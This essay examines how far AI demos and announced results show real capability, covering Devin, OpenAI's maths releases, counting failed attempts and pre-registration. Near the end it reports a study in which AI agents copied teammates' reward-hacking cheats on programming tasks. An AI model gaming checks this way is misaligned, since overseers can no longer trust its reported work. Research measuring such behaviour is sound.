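In a December 2024 livestream, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 75% on the ARC puzzles, the predecessors of the games in ARC-AGI-3. After OpenAI released o3 publicly the following April, the team behind the puzzles tried to test it at its highest reasoning setting. The team spent more than $50,000, but the model kept running out of time and returned answers to fewer than half of the tasks. The best stable result was 56%, at the medium setting. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*,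 considers this a serious blow to OpenAI's credibility.

The result is weaker evidence than that because a task that runs out of time doesn't show what the model would have answered, and the released o3 may have differed from the one in the livestream. The check does show that customers could not easily get the advertised performance, but not whether OpenAI expected them to.

In an older case, Google announced that its language model PaLM beat all publicly available models on many language tasks. Variants of PaLM scored 69.6% on a test of academic knowledge, while a rival model from OpenAI scored 65%. But Chan notes that people now generally consider PaLM the worse of the two for most uses. OpenAI's model was much better at coding and mathematics. It also improved when users asked it to reason in steps, while PaLM often got worse. Google's scores may have been correct and its researchers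 sincere, but an average over many subjects did not show the differences that mattered most to users.

Outside examination can also make a result look stronger. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had no statistically significant effect on people's ability to plan a biological weapon, which was the convenient result for the company. Chan points out that the study split the work into five stages and used a statistical correction meant for five unrelated questions. When the stages are treated as parts of one task, the improvements add up to a significant effect for experts.

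### What sceptics missed

Ignoring demonstrations because of these cases would probably have led to a larger mistake about where AI was heading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

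Todd, who was more optimistic than most, also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a difficult programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress. Todd found that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

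At least one bold forecast overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on total employment or economic output.

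Todd's evidence suggests that a sceptic could be right about a demonstration film and still badly wrong in forecasting the next two years. But the evidence concerns forecasts, and does not show whether people who distrusted demonstrations made the worst forecasts.

### How Devin came into ordinary use

Devin is a good example because outsiders measured it both soon after its launch and much later. In the table below, a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it means accepting the change.

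| Period | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, Cognition | A quarter of SWE-bench | 13.86% solved |
| December 2024, tuliren | 10 tasks | 1 full success |
| Published January 2025, Husain and colleagues | 20 tasks | 3 successes |
| June to August 2026, Amplifying | 63,599 public pull requests | 60.3% merged |
| August to October 2026, Amplifying | 83,590 public pull requests | 70.4% merged |

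Use grew even while Devin was still unreliable. Four months after the disappointing first test, tuliren (2025) reported in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* that the company had kept its subscription. tuliren had learned to split large jobs into smaller ones and to expect Devin to finish only 30% to 50% of the work. About a year and a half after the launch, Cognition reported hundreds of thousands of merged pull requests but still rated Devin "junior at execution". In 2026 Cognition reported annualised revenue of $492 million, a figure that also covers another of its products, and clients including Goldman Sachs and Mercedes-Benz (The Decoder, *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation*, 2026).

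The merge rates do not mean that Devin now does 70% of what people ask. Amplifying's *Devin* (2026) warns that merged code is not necessarily correct. In the later period, 86.9% of merged requests had no recorded review on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and in a smaller sample half were merged within 23 minutes. The rates exclude sessions in which Devin gives up without proposing a change. Users have also had time to learn which jobs suit it.

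Even the ten-point rise within 2026 may partly reflect a change in who was using Devin. In the earlier period, covered by Amplifying (2026), 1,756 people had opened the roughly 12,600 most recent requests in a sample. In the later period, 1,220 people had opened about as many, so a smaller group was using Devin more heavily. The figures show that people routinely use Devin for real work, and the 2024 film was accurate to that extent. But this took more than a year, and nine months after the launch Devin still failed at most of the tasks outsiders gave it.

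Real results on the Erdős problems followed the false alarm much faster. On 4 January 2026, ten days after their mistake over Problem 333, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728 for which nobody could find an earlier proof. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini model, given 700 open problems, had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May a separate DeepMind team reported that an agent had solved 9 out of 353 problems, about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Quanta Magazine describes these results and OpenAI's, which by then included one on a famous problem about distances between points.

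Weil's claim was therefore wrong when he made it, but AI did begin to solve Erdős problems within months. The DeepMind figures also show that a list of ten successes would reveal little about reliability, because an agent that solves 2.5% of problems would solve about ten out of 400.

### A good forecast and a poor measurement

A demonstration can mislead people about how reliable a system is now and still be a useful sign of what later systems will do. A filmed success shows that the system can do the task at least occasionally. Developers then only need to make that ability more dependable, and they can often do so quickly.

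Suppose an agent succeeds once in every 20 attempts, odds of 1 to 19, and better models double those odds every three months, a pace chosen only for illustration. After a year the odds would be 16 to 19, a success rate of 46%. After two years they would be 256 to 19, or 93%. A viewer of the film who thought the agent was reliable would have been badly wrong at the time, but right about its successor two years later.

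| Success rate when filmed | One year later | Two years later | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 29 months |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 22 months |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 16 months |

This also explains how people can see progress and still underestimate it. Todd admits overlooking that, when progress is steady in this sense, an improvement from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects an agent to gain two percentage points every few months will predict far too slow an improvement.

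Knowing the success rate behind a film still matters for forecasting. The film would look the same in all three rows of the table, but the agents reach 90% more than a year apart. The pace of improvement matters even more. If the odds doubled only once a year, the same agents would need between about five and ten years to reach 90%. Two measurements of the same kind of task, taken some months apart, give at least a rough idea of the pace, which one film can't show.

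A company deciding whether to buy Devin in December 2024 needed to know what it could already do, and Answer.AI's 20 tasks were a much better guide to that than the demo video. A university deciding what to teach programmers who would graduate in 2027 needed to forecast what such tools would be able to do by then, so the jump from 1.96% to 13.86% on SWE-bench mattered more than Devin's failures in 2024.

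Selection can make demonstrations look like better forecasts than they are. Devin and the Erdős problems are easy to trace because further progress followed. People tend to forget products that looked impressive on film but never became reliable. Agents may also improve more slowly at work that is hard to check automatically than at programming or mathematics. A fair test would start with every demonstration a group of companies published in, say, the first half of 2024. Researchers would define ordinary use before looking at the outcomes, then count how many demonstrations had reached it after one year and after two. Willison (2026) makes a checkable forecast that by 2029 a small team will have used AI to build a browser good enough for everyday use.

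## What should developers disclose about the attempts behind a result?

In a sampling disclosure, a developer reports how many attempts it made, how it chose the tasks and how it picked the outputs it showed. Cognition's film of Devin did not show how many freelance jobs the company had tried, and Weil's post about the Erdős problems left out how many problems the researchers had given to GPT-5. A sampling disclosure would have included both numbers.

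The table gives a minimum record, with invented entries for a film of an agent building the message-posting site from earlier sections.

| What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|
| How it chose the tasks | Three from a list of 12 that customers had asked for, because viewers would recognise them |
| How many tasks it tried | Three: a message site, a booking site and a shop |
| Attempts at each task | Message site 7, booking site 4, shop 10 |
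| Prompts and changes to them | Full text of the final prompts, and four earlier versions of the one for the message site |
| Human help | None in the filmed attempt; an engineer restarted the database in two others |
| Compute | About 50 minutes and $30 per attempt, failures included |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first working site, or after ten attempts |
| How it picked what it showed | The message site worked and looked better than the booking site; the shop never worked |

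A viewer who reads this record learns that the agent succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts. Leaving out a single line can make the rest misleading. If the developer disclosed the number of attempts but not the number of tasks, it could leave out the shop task and report 2 successes in 11 attempts. The record should also name the exact model, since customers may get a different one.

### What counts as an attempt

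A developer can hide failures by choosing which runs count as complete attempts. Suppose it starts an agent 30 times to build a website. Six runs crash within a minute, the developer halts another 12 because they seem to be going wrong, and the remaining 12 run to the end. Nine of those produce a working site. The success rate is 75% if only finished runs count, 38% if the halted ones count too, and 30% if all runs count. Leaving out the halted runs biases the rate most, because the developer halted them for looking like failures.

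The safest rule is to count an attempt whenever the system receives the task, however the attempt ends. A developer who thinks crashes are weak evidence about the agent can list them separately, so that readers can calculate the success rate with or without them.

Retries inside the system are harder to classify. Some agents write several drafts, test them and return the best one. If the customer's version does this automatically, the drafts all belong to one attempt, and readers can see from the compute figure how much work went into it. But if one of the developer's engineers picks the best draft, each draft is a separate attempt, because customers won't have that engineer to choose for them. Follow-up messages raise the same question, since a session in which someone types "try again" six times can easily be mistaken for one attempt.

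Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of its October 2026 mathematics results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the model got no follow-up hints on those results. But the statement leaves open how many times OpenAI sent each prompt, because if a developer sends the same prompt 20 times, each answer still comes from a single prompt.

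### Stopping at the first success

Even a developer that reports every attempt can give the wrong impression if readers don't know when it stopped. Suppose it keeps trying one task until the agent succeeds, then truthfully reports one success in k attempts. If the agent's success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the first success comes on attempt k with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1). The average of the reported rate, 1/k, is therefore

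p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, this comes to about 40%. The main reason is that one developer in five succeeds immediately and reports 100%.

The bias nearly disappears when the developer adds up attempts over many tasks. With 100 tasks of this kind, the agent would need about 500 attempts to succeed once at each, and 100 successes in 500 attempts is a 20% success rate. A single film has no such total, so viewers need to know the stopping rule.

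### How far unreported attempts can move a rate

Developers often can't give an exact count, because nobody recorded the early runs. An upper limit on the missing attempts is still useful. If a developer reports s successes in n attempts and left out at most m others, the success rate over all of them is lowest when every missing attempt failed and highest when every one succeeded:

s / (n + m) ≤ success rate ≤ (s + m) / (n + m)

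With 8 successes in 10 reported attempts and up to 10 unreported ones, the rate lies between 8/20 and 18/20, or 40% and 90%.

| Unreported attempts, at most | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 53% | 87% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% |
| 40 | 16% | 96% |

The two limits differ by m / (n + m), the largest share of the attempts that could be missing. A developer who wants to claim that the agent succeeded more than half the time must be able to say that no more than five attempts were left out. If m has no limit, the lowest possible rate falls towards zero, and the report supports only the claim that the agent succeeded at least eight times.

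The true rate is probably nearer the bottom of the range, since people have more reason to leave out failures than successes. This isn't certain, because engineers also leave some successful casual runs unrecorded.

The limits describe only the 20 attempts the developer made, and future attempts may go differently. With such a small sample, the standard 95% confidence interval is 19% to 64% for 8 successes and 68% to 99% for 18, so the agent's long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

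### Ten results and no count of failures

Around 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to, or major advances on, ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, found by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The results included better limits on how densely spheres can pack in many dimensions. OpenAI also published versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

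Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, considered OpenAI's disclosure decently transparent but wanted to see the prompts. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. A newsletter by thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as confirming that the company tried other major problems without success, but Brown gave no number either. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 50% if OpenAI tried 20 problems, and 1% if it tried 1,000.

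The published cost has the same gap. OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. Willison read this as the cost per problem, while Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* read it as the total, which fits OpenAI's wording better. That would make each solution cost about $200. But if the model solved only one problem in ten, and failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI spent about $2,000 per solution.

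OpenAI also had to correct its description of the tasks, which originally said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, two of the most exciting results built on recent work without properly citing it. The sphere-packing proof relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and another proof combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. The proofs were unaffected, but the problems had been less neglected than readers first thought, and disclosing the number of attempts would not have revealed that.

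OpenAI also did not say how an existing model would have done on the same problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave all ten problems to Anthropic's Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five within 24 hours. Marcus complained that OpenAI had run no control group, and thezvi agreed that it would have been more responsible to give an earlier OpenAI model the same problems and a similar budget.

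However, Fable's five out of ten is weak evidence of its success rate on open problems in general. Alpöge used a list of ten problems that Astra had just solved, so Astra's score is ten out of ten by construction, and everyone knew that solutions existed and that a model could find them.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

When OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a newer internal model on 6 October, it also disclosed how many problems it had given the model. The total was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts were organised into 372 families of related results, which is about 9.3% of the number of problems.

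That figure depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Families with a full or special-case solution | about 335 | 8.4% |
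| All families | 372 | 9.3% |
| All manuscripts, if each settled a different problem | 722 | 18% |

The figure in the last row is probably much too high, because some manuscripts mainly support others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, for example, depends on two other new papers from the same release. But a family could cover several of the 4,000 problems, in which case 9.3% is too low. Readers would need a list matching problems to families to settle this.

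Whichever row one chooses, a model that solves even 6% of these problems is extraordinarily capable, because mathematicians had failed to solve them, in some cases for decades. It might do far better on the smaller questions that come up in a mathematician's daily work, but we can't tell how much better from the 4,000 problems.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's top chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost at between $100 and $1,000. The average excludes problems the model failed to solve. If each of those used as much computing as each success, OpenAI spent the equivalent of about 32 hours per result. The true figure may be higher, because a model can stop early if it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches its limit.

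The average also doesn't show how long the most famous result took. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours.

### Why 9% and 45% can both be right

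Leech and colleagues call the October result "insanely impressive" but point out that about 9% is well below the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They take the 45% from a social media post by Elliot Glazer. The two rates would be comparable only if the problems, the effort and the way of counting were similar.

Task choice alone could explain the difference. A team testing a new model might begin with the problems it considers promising and add the rest later. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. If those were the 45% it solved, it had tried about 220 problems. If those 220 were also among the 4,000, the model solved about 100 of them and 272 of the other 3,780, or 7%. The overall rate would then have fallen from 45% to 9% without any change in the model.

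Effort may have differed too. In September OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a team of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Three hours of ordinary computing per result is a tiny fraction of that. The counting could also differ, because the earlier rate may have been based on single problems, while 372 is the number of families.

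The 9% is still useful. It is the share of problems in one large set on which the model made some progress, and a later model's score on the same set, with the same budget, would be a good measure of improvement.

### Selection and proof

If a model tries 4,000 problems and proves one theorem, the proof is as correct as if the model had tried only that one. A film of a working website is different, because viewers can learn little from it about the next website. But people also infer from the release of a proof how often the model will solve problems they give it, and failed attempts matter for that inference.

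This holds fully only when someone has verified the proof. Suppose a model tries 1,000 problems and produces 50 correct proofs and 950 wrong ones, and a reviewer passes all the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. Of the 69 proofs that pass, 19 (28%) are wrong. If the model had tried only 100 problems and got 50 right, the same reviewer would pass one wrong proof along with the 50 correct ones. So a reader who has only an unchecked proof has good reason to ask how many others the model wrote.

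Lean largely removes this problem, because it rejects any proof with a gap. All ten August results had Lean proofs. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the newer results. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

### What the mathematicians asked for

A week before the October release, a group of leading researchers told AI companies what to publish. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of the members about an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, and they take no payment. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing that limits their public statements,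 apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Its other recommendations are for companies that run such tests anyway. The most important one here is that a company releasing many results at once should publish a document stating how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

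OpenAI says it drew on this advice, and it followed part of it:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Refused |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on problems attempted, about 4,000 in all |
| Explain how the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
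| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours on average |
| Provide computer-checked proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42% of results by 10 October |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it explores alternatives |
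| Fund work to help people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The count of attempts is the biggest improvement on August. The prompts are the weakest part, since ten out of 372 is under 3%, and readers also need to know how OpenAI picked the ten. The words "comparable difficulty" also matter, because a developer could pad its list with hopeless problems to make the failures look excusable, or with easy ones to raise the success rate. Totals by difficulty are therefore more informative than a single total.

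AGMAI also wants companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem. The Navier–Stokes result shows why this is useful. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, then set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. Readers can therefore estimate roughly how many problems OpenAI attempted, and they know that other people's progress influenced its choice of problems.

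The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after information about their work reached the company. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved is a hint about where a large effort is likely to succeed. This history matters for judging whether the model can find promising problems unaided, but not for judging whether the theorem is true, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a Lean proof.

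Even a complete record of attempts would not satisfy some mathematicians, because their dispute with OpenAI is about who should do mathematics and how. The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that OpenAI ignored AGMAI's central request, which was to stop this kind of testing. OpenAI replies that it needs to test its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists.

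### Lists that developers do not write

Outsiders can avoid the question of how a developer chose its problems by drawing up their own list. For instance, they could rank open problems by how often papers mention them, fix the top 100, and count how many of the 100 problems AI has solved a year later.

No company could improve that count by leaving out its failures, because every unsolved problem would stay on the list. But the count would combine the work of several companies and many people, who could try each problem as often as they liked, so it would not measure any one model's success rate. Famous problems also attract more effort than obscure ones.

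Such a count would be better evidence of the whole field's progress than OpenAI's 9%, but a mathematician deciding whether to give a problem to one particular model would learn more from OpenAI's figure.

If such a list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, it should count only papers from before the results, because solving a problem makes people write about it. AI systems can also compile the list. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results include 90 of the "top 500" problems in an AI-made ranking. That is 18% of the list, but it is a success rate only if OpenAI tried all 500. A developer can remove that doubt by attempting every problem on a list made by others. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with the ten problems of the First Proof challenge.

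### Reporting standards

Most existing standards concern the tools and computing behind a result, and few deal with failed attempts. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026) asks mathematicians to include a section on tools and computing resources in their papers. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It warns that press releases can distort the public's view of AI. But it doesn't ask anyone to count failures, so an author could follow it fully and still report one success without mentioning 49 failed attempts.

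NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors in a checklist whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper, for example on failed experiments. Readers can then at least learn that unreported work exists. But the checklist applies to research papers, while companies often present their products in blog posts and videos, which no conference reviews.

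Test organisers can impose stricter rules because developers want a place in their rankings. Arena publishes a public model's score whatever it turns out to be, and ARC Prize labels each result with the software that produced it. Neither rule covers what a developer tried privately beforehand.

Voluntary transparency can also decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which university researchers score AI companies on what they publish, reported an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The questions and the companies changed between the two years, so the averages are not strictly comparable. The index also covers much more than sampling disclosure, including training data. To measure sampling disclosure directly, researchers could check every launch announcement from one year for the eight items in the minimum record.

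### Reasons to keep the record private

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed prompt may contain methods that took months to develop, and logs may include customers' data. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the full prompt could help an attacker. Competition is a concern even in pure mathematics. According to Willison, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its Navier–Stokes result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for Anthropic.

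These reasons apply much more to prompts and logs than to numbers. Saying that an agent succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts reveals no method or customer data. Under AGMAI's request, a company can likewise report how many problems its model failed to solve without naming them. Naming the problems would help mathematicians see where current methods stop working, but it would also help rival companies.

Developers have less excuse than they used to for not recording every attempt, because software that runs agents can number each run and save the result automatically. Reconstructing the history afterward is much harder, so developers need to start the record before they know whether the project will succeed.

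Developers' fear of looking bad is a harder objection to answer. Critics could only remark that the denominator was missing when OpenAI gave none in August, but once it gave one in October, they could compare 9% with 45%. A developer that discloses its failures may look worse than a silent rival even if its system is better. Readers could correct for this by treating a missing denominator as a bad sign, and organisers of rankings or conferences could require one from everyone.

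### A log that nobody else can read

Even a disclosure that looks complete depends on the developer's honesty and memory, because readers can't compare it with a private log. The team may have forgotten runs from before it started counting, or another team may have tried the same task without telling anyone. A dishonest developer can leave runs out. Readers should therefore treat a disclosed number of attempts as a minimum, and use the limits given earlier to see how much a few missing attempts would matter.

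The number of attempts is one of the easier details to check. If the software numbers its runs and the film shows run 41, viewers can ask about the first 40. Total computing costs should roughly match the number of attempts multiplied by the cost of each. Employees who saw the failures can also contradict the company's figure, but only if the company publishes one.

Requiring developers to state the number of attempts also makes it harder to mislead viewers without lying. A developer that shows a single success and says nothing about its other attempts can tell itself that viewers know how demonstrations work. If it has to state the number and remembers forty failures, it must either report them or knowingly publish a false number. A sincere developer that has to give the same number may discover that it doesn't know it.

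## Does pre-registration keep developers from choosing the result afterwards?

A developer who discloses every attempt can still decide what counts as a success after seeing the outputs. Pre-registration requires the developer to decide earlier, by publishing a dated plan for the test and its analysis before anyone knows the results. Readers can later compare the announcement with the plan. Medical researchers have registered trials publicly since 2000, and psychologists have since adopted the practice. Experience in these fields suggests that a plan does little unless somebody outside the team checks it.

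### What a plan fixes in advance

A plan for testing an agent that builds websites might look like this:

| What the plan fixes | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale on 1 March | Switching to a stronger in-house version |
| Tasks | 40 sites drawn at random from customers' requests | Dropping the sites that fail |
| Prompt budget | Ten rewordings on practice sites, then one frozen prompt | Rewording the prompt after a failure in the test |
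| Attempts | One per site | Retrying until a site works |
| Scoring | A site counts if it passes all its tests | Accepting sites that nearly work |
| Exclusions | Rerun a site only if the test server crashes, and then always | Blaming the network for failures alone |
| Publication | All 40 results by 1 April | Keeping a bad score private |

Suppose a developer could choose among three metrics, four prompts and five subsets of the tasks. That allows 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 analyses, of which the developer registers only one. If the agent is no better than its predecessor, and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing a clear improvement by luck, the registered analysis has a 5% chance of misleading readers. With 60 independent analyses, the chance that at least one shows a clear improvement is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Real analyses share tasks, so their results overlap and the chance is lower. It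 would be about 40% if the 60 were equivalent to ten independent analyses. The developer can still run and publish the other 59, as long as it labels them exploratory.

The metric alone can change the conclusion. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many, but one that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation in the same data.

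In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tried 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in choices such as the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, language models seemed to show strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

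In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

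Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on at least one outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

Registration began at the same time for every trial in the sample, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. For example, routine heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift towards comparing drugs with more effective alternatives, since the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed. They do not claim that registration caused the decline.

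Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The two groups were not matched by topic, so they may have tested different kinds of claim.

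O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard articles and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but researchers still choose the format themselves, and they may prefer it for claims they doubt. O'Mahony leaves open whether the format caused the difference.

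Registered reports also stop journals from favouring positive results, so the gap does not measure the effect of a plan alone. Pre-registration without a promise of publication has a weaker record. In a comparison of 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no registration, 69% of the pre-registered results were positive, compared with 68% of the others. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, which makes real effects easier to find, but adjusting for this made no difference. Researchers had again chosen whether to register. For AI developers, this suggests that the promise to publish may matter at least as much as the plan.

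Publishing a plan doesn't stop people from departing from it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015 for outcome switching, in which researchers leave out, demote or add outcomes without telling readers. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The trials' researchers correctly reported only 76% of the 97 main outcomes they had specified in advance, and they added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

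Changing a plan can be reasonable, and Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the researchers declared it. They added two outcomes to their own study and declared them. Their project measured how often researchers break their plans, but it did not measure how much the plans help, because it did not compare registered trials with unregistered ones.

Checking each trial took one to seven hours. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. A developer's registered plan would have even less effect if nobody compared it with the launch announcement.

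### Proposals and trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have discussed pre-registration for years. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drafted questions for registering studies of language software and argued for registered reports. Two workshops, the first at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, reviewed study plans before the results existed. But *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for making pre-registration compulsory, reports that AI research venues still didn't require it.

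Developers need to try things out before they can write a sensible plan, so Hofman and colleagues split registration into two stages. Researchers first register the question, the data and the measure of success. They then develop their model and register again just before the final test. In a trial exercise, several machine-learning researchers might have reported biased results without this procedure. The developer of a website agent would first register the tasks and scoring, then try out prompts on practice sites and register the chosen one.

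Vaccaro's template also requires researchers to disclose the work they did before registration, such as trying 15 prompts before choosing one. They must specify the exact model version, the full prompts, a limit on retries and a rule for handling refusals.

Reporting standards have begun to reward registration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party helps when a public plan would reveal too much to attackers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a verifiable public plan existed before anyone built the test.

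Recent experiments show that pre-registration is practical even with thousands of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 pre-registered experiments with 20,111 agents, which tested whether agents copy one another's cheating on programming tasks. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

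Vaid also reported results that were weak or didn't fit the theory. The prediction was that acceptance would drive the copying, but most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. When a fresh agent took over with only another agent's notes, exposure to a cheat made little difference on a new problem (39% cheated, compared with 32%). Vaid works at a university and was not selling the agents. A company advertising a product would have little reason to include results like these.

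Smaller teams can register a plan by saving a dated file in a public code repository. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a project that did this before each pilot and published a negative result. The team also wrote a script to enforce its plans, but later found no evidence that the script had ever run.

### First Proof in February 2026

The closest public equivalent to a registered capability test is First Proof, a challenge organised by mathematicians. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet written about publicly. They posted the answers in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February. Developers could not choose the problems, look up the organisers' solutions or extend the deadline.

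The organisers set few other rules. Anyone could enter, with any model and as many attempts as they liked, and there was no formal grading. The organisers asked for full transcripts and said the problems were not yet a benchmark.

OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model and posted all ten attempts as 13 February ended in California. At first OpenAI thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. A week after the deadline, it believed at least five answers had a high chance of being correct, and experts were still reviewing several others.

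People sometimes told the model to retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

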